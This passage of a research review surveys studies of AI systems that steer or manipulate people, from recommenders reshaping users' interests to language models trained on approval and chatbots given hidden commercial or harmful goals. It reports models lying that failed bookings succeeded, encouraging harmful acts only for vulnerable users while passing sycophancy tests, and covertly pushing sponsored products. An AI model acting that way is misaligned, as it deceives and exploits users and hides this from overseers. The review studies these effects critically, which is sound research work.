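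Tian and colleagues also note that one could view the person's reward as fixed and only her subgoals as changing. Someone who switches trays may still want to put the object away, as she did before. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a robot can change someone's immediate goal than that it can change her deeper preferences.

### How training can reveal an incentive

In the prediction example, an agent that values only the present round never steers. But *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that a training process can produce far-sighted behaviour even when the stated objective is short-sighted. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data an algorithm receives, caused by its own earlier behaviour. For example, recommendations can change what users click on.

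Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited training. A different training method can reveal a hidden incentive without any change to the reward.

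In one test, Krueger and colleagues had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward but takes a full point off the next. An agent that counts only the current reward should therefore defect, and ordinary learners did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each learner still counted only its current reward. A learner that had recently cooperated faced better conditions at selection, so the procedure was more likely to copy it.

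Selection was not the only cause of cooperation. A simple learner with a discount factor of zero also cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it credited its current cooperation with rewards that came from cooperating earlier.

A company could set up a similar selection process without noticing. It might train its recommender on immediate clicks, but each quarter keep the version whose users clicked most over the whole quarter. The company would then be more likely to keep a version that happened to make users easier to please.

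Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and they came back more often when they liked the top article. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The audience typically narrowed to one type of user within a few hundred steps. A recommender can therefore end up with a predictable audience by changing its users or by driving some of them away.

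Population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did, but only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate. Below that level, it changed them less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. But they built the effect of articles on users into the simulation, so the result doesn't show whether real users respond this way.

### Which version of a person should judge?

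Some changes in people are welcome, so an agent that never influenced anyone would miss chances to help. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what an agent should maximise when its actions can change the standard by which the person judges them. They write that standard as θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action influences both the next state and the next θ:

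$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})\sim T(\,\cdot\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The reward for a step is $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, but the model doesn't specify whether θ is the person's standard at that moment, at the start, at the end or at some other point.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how θ changes under the agent's policy with how it would have changed if the agent had done nothing. Unlike Sagheb and colleagues' definition, this includes changes that don't benefit the agent. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it changes the course of θ.

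In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories. His original self rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure at +100. If Bob's self at each moment does the rating, converting him increases total reward from the third step onward. They also prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. In the prediction example, the average reward is 0.9 with steering and 0.6 without it, so steering would eventually yield more total reward even if those five rounds reduced reward by much more.

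Shortening the horizon can remove this incentive, but it can also create others. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so only an agent with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. This is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converting someone like Bob pays over a long horizon |
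| Final reward | The person at the end | Converting Bob pays even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | The selves she would have had without the agent | Gives up on improving on that course, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if her preferences develop as they would without the agent | Rules out helpful influence and often permits only inaction |
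| Myopic reward | The person now, over one step | Still favours clickbait and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that self, and the agent may still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become | Often permits only inaction |

They liken recommenders that plan ahead to the first row, and the usual way of training language models on human ratings to the second.

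Initial reward has perhaps the least obvious weakness. An agent that maximises it ignores changes in a person's preferences when it adds up rewards, but its actions still cause such changes. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. The agent would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would come to rate every step at −10.

ParetoUD avoids this by requiring every possible version of the person to rate the agent's policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better for one version without making it worse for another. The rule protects both Derek and Bob, but it can forbid useful help. If a pupil who dislikes algebra would rather her tutor did nothing, the tutor can't teach her, even if she would later be glad of the lessons.

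These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The agent in these examples already knows how the person's preferences will change and how each version of her would judge the result, so better prediction would not prevent the failures. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe a change most people would welcome. A formula that uses only those numbers would give that change the same score as Bob's.

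### Chatbots that learn from approval

A thumbs-up is also a reward that depends on a person's behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model from Meta on its best- and worst-rated conversations. Other language models played the users. The model had already had safety training and rarely behaved badly at the start, but harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training in all four settings:

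| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Therapy | Encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted encouragement |
| Booking | Lie that a failed booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Leave out the risks of a harmful act the user was considering |
| Politics | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity were no different from before training. A reader of 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with users from the 2%. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion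 parameters, also became more harmful after training on user feedback. When Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by saying it was for the user's own good.

In most of these cases, the model finds people who are already easy to please rather than making them so. The vulnerable users in the therapy setting already wanted encouragement, and each conversation lasted a single exchange, so the model could not get more reward by changing them. The advice setting is closer to Russell's argument, because the model made users more likely to act harmfully and they then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. But Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to enjoy the harmful act, a choice the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

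They also tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but training became unstable and the model was not significantly more harmful than one trained over one or two. So the study shows that approval can reward manipulation, but gives little evidence that a chatbot will accept lower ratings now to make a user more compliant later.

Some attempts to reduce the harm only changed its form. For example, when another model filtered harmful conversations out of the booking assistant's training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from making them.

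Later work suggests that the setting matters greatly. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. They measured exploitation as how much more harmful a model's answers were to those users than to the rest. Larger models tended to exploit them less in the therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84), but more in the advice (+0.81) and politics (+0.72) settings.

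To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gave the advice chatbot the role of a therapist. With this change, larger models no longer exploited users more than smaller ones did. The pattern resembled that of the original therapy setting only after the researchers also described the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in how users wrote. They conclude that larger models respond better to clear signs that caution is needed, but are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's wish for validation.

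The training method also affects which behaviours a model can learn. Eshuijs and colleagues had each model write five answers to the same prompt and reinforced the better ones, so a harmful answer that the model almost never gave was unlikely to be reinforced. Williams and colleagues picked the best and worst sixteenth of a large pool of conversations, which makes it easier for a rare but successful harmful answer to enter the training data.

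This may be how safety training protects some models. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training became roughly as exploitative in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models. But a model's initial behaviour was a poor predictor of what it would learn. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no exploitation for the first half of its training and then became worse than two smaller models from the same family. The models could also raise their ratings in harmless ways, such as by asking the user questions, so none of them had to do harm to earn reward.

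Training language models to win approval can make them more dishonest, but it doesn't always. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that a simulated audience of 20 people would prefer. Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm. With one method, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, and the audience preferred its posts to those of the untrained version 57.5% of the time. Llama also became more popular with the same method, but its share of posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

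El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on real people, who preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Training on simulated approval can therefore affect real people's choices. But people chose between two finished descriptions, so the test measured how well the model appealed to their existing tastes.

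## Can a model of human learning be used against the learner?

A machine needs a model of how experience changes people's choices if it is to exploit how they learn, and not just their existing tastes. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, fitted such a model to records of people's choices, trained a second program to exploit it, and tested that program on new people.

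The model is a small recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state *x* from one trial to the next. It updates this state using the person's last action *a*, the reward *r* she received and what she now sees, *o*. It then predicts her next action:

$$x_t=f_\Theta(x_{t-1},\,a_{t-1},\,r_{t-1},\,o_t),\qquad \pi_t=\mathrm{softmax}(Wx_t)$$

The softmax function turns the state *x* into a probability for each action, and training maximizes the probability of the recorded actions. The state is similar to the internal model $\theta_H$ of Tian and colleagues, and $f_\Theta$ is similar to their learning dynamics, but the numbers in *x* have no stated meaning.

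Dezfouli and colleagues then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train an "adversary" against it, because training on real people would have taken far too many trials. The adversary decides which rewards the simulated person gets, or what she sees next, and scores points when she behaves as intended. In two of the three tasks, the network also ran alongside each real participant and took in her choices, and the adversary used the network's resulting state to decide what to do next.

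### Hiding half of the rewards

In the first task, people chose 100 times between a square on the left and one on the right. A smiley face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they had not. The adversary tried to get people to choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible. Before each choice, it decided whether each square would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so neither square was better overall.

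The researchers fitted the network to data from 484 people who had done the task without an adversary, then tested the adversary on 157 others. Those 157 people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect when both squares have equal rewards (p < .001). The test had no control group, so the 50% is a theoretical baseline.

The adversary could do this because people see only the result for the square they choose. It tended to put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when she was not. Suppose she has an 85% chance of choosing the target when it has a reward, and a 15% chance of choosing the other square when that one does. She will find about 21 of the target's 25 rewards but only about four of the other square's 25, and will reasonably conclude that the target is better.

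In simulations, the adversary began with a run of rewards on the target square, then rewarded it only occasionally, which saved rewards for later while largely keeping the simulated person's preference for it. If she tried the other square, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a while. One simulated person tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try elsewhere, so the adversary placed rewards on the other square just after she had tried it, when she was unlikely to choose it.

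### Inducing mistakes and building trust

The second task tested self-control. On each of 350 trials, people had to press the space bar if they saw a "go" shape and do nothing if they saw a "no-go" shape, which appeared in 10% of trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It planned that order using a network fitted to the responses of 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, and it received no information about how the current participant was responding.

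The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order (p < .001). The adversary had moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people are more likely to press by mistake, but it did not bunch them all together, which would probably have made people more careful. The effect is small, about two extra errors in 350 trials. The researchers also collected the adversarial data later instead of assigning people to the two orders at random, so some of the difference could come from differences between the two groups of people.

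The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round a human investor receives 20 units, worth a cent each, and sends some amount *y* to a trustee. The experimenter triples it, and the trustee returns a share *q* of the tripled amount. Their earnings for the round are

$$\text{investor}=20-y+3qy,\qquad \text{trustee}=3y(1-q)$$

Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people invest with a trustee that repaid at random. The participants generally invested more after a larger repayment. The researchers fitted a network to these choices and used it to train two adversaries to play the trustee. One, MAX, maximised its own earnings over the ten rounds. The other, FAIR, minimised the final gap between the two players' earnings.

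MAX began with generous returns, giving up to 75% to people who had invested little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Playing against 209 people, it earned significantly more than either the random trustee or FAIR (p < .001), though the paper shows the amounts only in a chart.

With 155 other people, FAIR produced a smaller final gap than MAX or the random trustee (p < .001). It had to plan ahead, because a trustee can't always equalise a round. If the investor sends fewer than 5 of her 20 units, she ends up ahead even if the trustee returns nothing. FAIR therefore made large repayments early on to encourage investment, and later adjusted them to what people sent. Its reward depended only on the gap, not on how much the players earned. If the investor sends 10 units and the trustee returns a third, both players get 20, and this scored as well as when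 she sends all 20 and the trustee returns half, which gives both players 30.

MAX and FAIR used the same model of how people learn to trust, and both built trust in the early rounds. The difference between them was the reward, as it was for the language models that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained.

The adversaries did somewhat worse with people than in simulation. In the two-square task, simulated people chose the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 70% for real people. This may be because the people who supplied the training data differed from those who faced the adversary. An adversary can also push people into situations that were rare in the training data, where the network's predictions are less reliable. Dezfouli and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using networks with no more than ten units.

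### A competition to bias a choice

The two-square task came from the Choice Engineering Competition, which Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice could steer people better than psychological rules of thumb, such as the idea that first impressions last. Entrants had to assign 25 rewards to each of two options over 100 trials so that people would choose the target option as often as possible. They submitted either a fixed schedule, in the static track, or a program that could respond to each person's choices, in the dynamic track.

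Two models, Q-learning and CATIE, featured prominently. The bandit learner described earlier follows the Q-learning rule. CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration) combines several habits, including repeating the last choice, following trends and relying on what happened in similar past situations.

Dan and Loewenstein found in simulation that optimised reward schedules steered a learner better than a simple schedule when they were optimised for the right model of that learner, and worse when they were optimised for the wrong one. The simple schedule, which put the target's rewards first and the other option's last, drew 55% of a simulated Q-learner's choices to the target. A fixed schedule optimised for Q-learning drew 64%, and an adaptive one drew 70%. Schedules optimised for CATIE drew 53% and 52% from the same Q-learner.

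The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a schedule based on CATIE won, significantly outperforming those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. However, its lead over the best intuitive schedule was small. In *Behind RaCaS*, one competitor reports that their team's fixed schedule, built on intuition, drew about 64% of choices, which was not significantly different from the static winner's result.

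The university's announcement also doesn't mention that an adaptive program beat every fixed schedule, or that its designers used no mathematical model of choice. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the program, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), which drew 69.8% of 262 people's choices to the target. Two versions of it each beat the best fixed schedule by about five percentage points (95% confidence intervals of 3 to 8 and 2 to 7), which implies that schedule drew about 65%.

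RaCaS rewarded the target in a pattern that people could discover. It first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth, before shortening the gaps again. If the person tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they had settled on the target again. Most of the other option's rewards came either at the same time as one of the target's or near the end. The idea came from informal tests in the laboratory, where people kept saying they had worked out the logic.

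About three quarters of the rewards people found were on the target. They found around 25 of the 50 in total, no more than they could expect from choosing at random. Those who divided their choices most evenly found 28 on average, while the rest found 24.6. By sticking to the pattern, people missed many of the rewards that had built up on the other side.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues take this as evidence that people value regularity for its own sake. But RaCaS also hid the other option's rewards, so in the participants' experience the target gave better rewards, and somebody with no interest in patterns might have preferred it too. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the appeal of predictability from that of control or of the rewards.

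### How good does the model have to be?

RaCaS and the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained had almost the same success, 69.8% and 70%, under the same limit on rewards and with participants from the same online labour market. They never competed directly, but the similar results suggest that steering people in this task doesn't require a detailed model of how they learn. Both programs responded to each person's choices and assigned rewards to options when the person was unlikely to choose them.

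A poor model of the learner can still make an adversary less effective. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary on Q-learners, and it drew 73.4% of a Q-learner's choices to the target, but only 58.1% of the choices made by the network fitted to people. The adversary trained for people did just as badly against a Q-learner, drawing 55.2% of its choices. Together with CATIE's win in the static track, these results suggest that simple Q-learning leaves out something important about how people choose. Eckstein and colleagues found the same when they tried to predict choices in a similar task.

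None of these results shows that CATIE or a recurrent network describes human learning correctly. People who learn in different ways can make the same choices, and a planner only has to predict which choice is likely to come next. The competition also ranked schedules by the average bias they produced, so a model could do well without predicting every individual's choices.

### Chatbots with a hidden goal

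A chatbot has far more ways to steer someone than a program that can only move rewards around. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Some used a search page and others talked to one of five leading language models. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so somebody who ignored sponsorship would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

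After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column below gives the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
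| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, without labels and with instructions to hide the promotion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The fairest comparison is between the neutral chatbot and the one that promoted books, because both used the same interface. The instruction to promote raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points. Much of the persuasion consisted of playing down other books by adding caveats or describing them flatly. Conversations with these tactics were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, although the researchers didn't vary the tactics experimentally.

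The warning and labels did not significantly reduce sponsored choices (p = .47). That comparison is weaker than the others because the two groups took part in separate experiments a few weeks apart.

It is also unclear how much anyone lost. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the rest. When Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar instead of their book, 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Once people learned which books the system had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups whose chatbot had promoted books. The study therefore shows that the chatbots strongly steered people's choices, but not that this did much harm.

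In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants hypothetical problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The problems were either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a friend. A harmful option for a purchase might be a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget or one with a costly subscription.

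Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version was instructed to help the user. Another had a hidden goal and a scoring system that gave 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the others and none for the good one. With purchases, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative version and 28.3% with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) With emotional problems, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. A third version had both the hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics, but it changed people's choices no more often than the hidden goal alone.

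The chatbots in both studies persuaded people without a fitted model of how those people learn. The manipulative agents in Sabour and colleagues' study came closer to having one, because they had each participant's personality scores and instructions to reason about the participant's beliefs, desires and emotions. But nobody had trained the agents on how those beliefs change with experience, and no chatbot in either study planned across repeated encounters. Any ability the chatbots had to predict a person's reaction came from the language model's general training.

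### Would this work outside the laboratory?

The reward-scheduling experiments gave people little reason to resist. A smiley face was worth a cent, so the people who explored most evenly under RaCaS gained only about three and a half cents over the others. With a month's wages at stake, more people would probably have kept checking the other option. The adversaries also controlled all the feedback participants received, and few companies have that much control over a customer. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report a large effect for RaCaS (d = 1.16). They also cite a meta-analysis of nudges (small changes to how choices are presented) that found an average effect of only 0.04 after correcting for publication bias. The two methods are very different, but the contrast is a good reason not to expect RaCaS to have such a large effect in ordinary life.

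The chatbot studies look more like ordinary use, especially the bookshop with its real catalogue, but they removed some common defences. Salvi and colleagues asked people not to look up the books elsewhere, and the products in Sabour and colleagues' study had no brands to check. Participants also had little to lose, because the purchases were either hypothetical or books costing a few dollars.

Some laboratory restrictions limited how much the machines could influence people. The two-square adversary had to give both options the same number of rewards, whereas a company can give its preferred option more. Salvi and colleagues chose sponsored books at random, but a real advertiser could match them to each reader's tastes.

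Effects also vary with the setting. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a Gemini model that had a covert goal, or read equally one-sided information cards. The model could change what people believed and did, but the results differed significantly between countries and topics. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how successful it was. A figure from American book buyers is therefore a poor guide to how much a chatbot could influence what people in India do with their savings.

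The largest gap is that participants had almost no chance to learn what they were facing. Each person played only ten rounds against the trust-game adversary, and it refused to repay anything in the last one, when the person could no longer respond. People might invest much less in a second game, as the drivers who met Sagheb and colleagues' car learned to get past it. An adversary trained on first-time players would have no data on how people behave after a betrayal.

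But short experience doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In the emotional problems that Sabour and colleagues used, people were if anything slightly more likely to switch to a harmful option in later problems than in earlier ones (p = .06). Someone who uses the same assistant every day has more time to notice a pattern in its advice, but she may also come to trust it more, and the assistant can record how she responds.

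## Do people notice being steered, and do they accept it?

Studies of steering often mix four measures: whether people notice that they have changed, whether they notice that the agent meant them to change, whether they approve, and whether they trust the agent afterwards. Suppose the commuter now hangs back every morning because of the way the car merges. She may not realise that she used to drive differently, or she may realise it but blame the traffic. If she thinks the car has been training her, she may or may not mind. Even if she minds, she may still trust the car not to hit her.

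Whether people seem to notice or accept being steered can depend on what is measured. Operators taught by Tian and colleagues' robot arm steered better without feeling that they had improved, while drivers who encountered Sagheb and colleagues' full planner did feel that they had changed their driving. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm handed people a toy ice cream cone, once directly and once after a series of feints copied from Turkish street vendors. Nobody told the participants to expect tricks. The 90 people in the analysis rated the robot as more deceptive, more enjoyable and more competent when it used the feints, but they also trusted it less and felt less safe. Neither enjoyment nor trust alone is therefore enough to judge whether people accept a deceptive robot.

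### A car that weighs influence against trust

Mun and colleagues' BAIT controller for repeated lane merges combines influence and trust in one objective. It uses a particle filter to estimate the driver's current strategy *z* and her view of the car, φ (0 for assertive, 1 for defensive). The filter holds many guesses and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence. BAIT keeps 20 guesses at φ and, for each one, 50 guesses at *z*.

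At every step the guesses at φ drift slightly, and each guess at *z* moves towards the driving style that its φ would produce. The car then gives more weight to guesses at *z* that explain the driver's last few actions. Her actions reveal φ only indirectly, through *z*, so the car also estimates what she has probably concluded from its own movements. It tracks how much those movements have looked like yielding, using the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.25. The car applies this evidence to φ only when it is ahead of her and within 25 metres, so that ordinary driving on an open road doesn't count.

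To choose an action, the planner tries 100 short sequences of actions and predicts how each would change the driver's belief. It scores that change with two costs:

$$C_{\text{infl}}=w_e(1-\mathcal H)^2+w_d\,\phi^2,\qquad C_{\text{trust}}=w_e\,\mathcal H^2+w_d(1-\phi)^2$$

$$C_{\text{belief}}=\beta\,C_{\text{infl}}+(1-\beta)\,C_{\text{trust}}$$

$\mathcal H$ is the entropy of her belief about whether the car will yield, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight $w_e$ is much larger than $w_d$, so the influence cost mainly rewards the car for keeping her unsure and the trust cost mainly rewards it for making her sure. The designer or the car sets β anywhere from 0 (only trust counts) to 1 (only influence counts). A separate rule effectively discards any sequence whose predicted risk of a collision or failed merge is too high.

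With the weights from the experiments, the costs for three drivers are:

| What the driver believes | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| The car will certainly yield (φ = 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| It is as likely to yield as not (φ = 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| The car will certainly not yield (φ = 0) | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The influence cost is almost as high for a driver who knows the car never gives way as for one who knows it always does. "Trust" in this formula means little more than predictability, because a car everybody expected to cut in would score nearly as well as one everybody expected to wait.

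Mun and colleagues compared three versions of the car. The trust car kept β at 0, and the influence car kept it at 1. The adaptive car switched between these settings from one merge to the next. It set β to 1 if it had succeeded in fewer than 60% of its last five merges or if it estimated φ at more than 0.7, and to 0 otherwise.

### What thirty drivers thought of it

Thirty people drove against all three cars in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, meeting each car in 20 merges. The researchers varied the order of the cars. Participants rated each one from 1 to 7:

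| Median rating | Trust car | Adaptive car | Influence car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted it to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Felt comfortable driving alongside it | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Felt tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Drivers made significantly less progress against the adaptive car than against the trust car (p < 0.01), and about as much as against the influence car (p = 0.811). They also trusted the adaptive car more than the influence car (p = 0.0128). Mun and colleagues conclude that the adaptive car preserved trust while still getting people to yield.

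The adaptive car lost less trust than the influence car. But the midpoint of the scale is 4, so the median driver did not trust the adaptive car to behave safely, and people felt equally tense around both cars. The p-value of 0.811 gives no sign that one car was more influential than the other, but with only 30 people it doesn't prove that they were equally influential.

The trust car was easy to predict and tended to yield, so drivers may have rated it well for either reason. Testing a predictable but assertive car on human drivers would have separated these explanations, but Mun and colleagues tested one only on simulated drivers. Those drivers made total progress of 1,963 against it, compared with 1,958 against the trust car and 1,534 against the influence car. Mun and colleagues infer that influence depends on the car being unpredictable, not on whether the driver expects it to push in.

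The simulated driver's rules largely determine that result. She becomes cautious when the entropy of her belief rises above 0.75, and aggressive when it stays below 0.70 for several steps. Entropy is the same for a driver who is 90% sure the car will yield and for one who is 90% sure it won't, so both turn aggressive. Few real drivers would speed up towards a car they expected to cut in regardless. A car that followed a simple, firm rule did keep its influence over real people on Cooper and colleagues' one-lane bridge.

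The filter's estimates were also never checked against what the drivers believed. Mun and colleagues report small errors for the human study, but they measured them against labels derived from the drivers' recorded behaviour using the same model of belief. Asking people before each merge whether they expected the car to yield would have been a better test. They also ran the adaptive controller on a small electric vehicle, which merged successfully in ten encounters with a human driver. This shows that the controller is fast enough for a real vehicle, but it adds no ratings.

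Of the four measures, the survey directly covered only trust afterwards. Comfort is at best a partial guide to approval. Drivers also rated whether they could anticipate the car (median 6 for the trust car and 4 for the adaptive one, p = 0.003). Nobody asked them whether the car had changed the way they drove, whether they thought it had meant to, or whether they felt manipulated.

### How often people notice

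In a shopping study, Salvi and colleagues instructed a chatbot to promote certain books, and 22.3% of the people who used it said, when asked afterwards, that they had noticed bias. The share was 14.6% when the chatbot also had instructions to hide the promotion. Most people missed the promotion because they never became suspicious. Those who noticed bias were usually right about the details, as 80% of the books they named in the first group and 68% in the second were ones the chatbot had promoted.

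*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 American voters who used a custom-built chatbot with the features of a commercial one. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, but only when there was a natural opening in the conversation. Over the next eight weeks, openings were rare, and 40% of these users never encountered the topic. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.36 for other participants who had a single openly persuasive conversation.

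Even this light steering affected how users rated the chatbot. On five-point scales, users of the steering chatbot rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias than users of the ordinary version rated theirs. Many users of the steering version never saw the arguments, and if only those who did reacted, their ratings would have risen by about twice as much. The two groups did not differ in their trust in the chatbot or in the number of messages they sent. But users of the steering version were less willing to keep using it (by 0.14 points) or recommend it (by 0.13), which a company that tracked only trust and usage would have missed.

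The comparison with an ordinary chatbot matters because people also suspect machines that are not steering them. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports that people reject free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions. In *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019), participants played 20 rounds against a simulated robot that tried to mislead them about where it was going, and all of them said its movements were intentional. Without answers from people who had met an honest robot, it is unclear how much of this was detection and how much was a general habit of seeing purpose in movement. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that adapt to individuals, notes that people often interpret a robot with a body as an intentional agent. The rates of noticing found in chatbot studies may therefore be lower than the rates for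 robots.

### What happens when somebody tells them

The simplest disclosure is to tell people only that their partner is a machine. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot. The bot rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long runs of defection. The researchers misled about half of the players about which kind of partner they had, so that they could separate the effect of the label from that of the partner's behaviour.

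Players cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with people, mainly because cooperation between people declined over the game. But believing that the partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which more than cancelled the bots' advantage. This reduction appeared by the second round and lasted through all 50, even though the bots kept rewarding cooperation. Another 190 people who knew they were playing a bot also read that people do better if they treat it like a human, but they behaved like those who had not read this. Players who cooperated more tended to earn more, so suspicion of bots probably cost players money.

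The effect of labelling a partner as AI seems to depend on the game. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), members of small groups contributed tokens to a common pot over ten rounds, and groups with a partner labelled as AI gave only a few tokens less than groups with a partner labelled as human. Players saw only group totals, which gave them less reason to think about any one partner. The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) describes both successes and failures for cooperative bots that weren't identified as bots. It also describes an openly identified bot that raised cooperation by advising players to connect with cooperators and drop defectors. A machine can therefore sometimes steer people who know what it is.

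People also learn nothing from an AI label if they have already guessed that they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw no label, some saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and some saw that label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim. Around 98% of people in every group knew that they were talking to an AI. By contrast, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) found that 786 people who had worked with teammates by text could tell AI teammates from human ones no better than chance, so a label would have given them new information.

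Two other experiments tested warnings about an AI's behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing them towards risky investments. About half saw a notice after the third reply, and from then on the screen marked each manipulative reply and could explain the tactic.

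| What people learned | Influence | Opinion of the AI or its makers |
|---|---|---|
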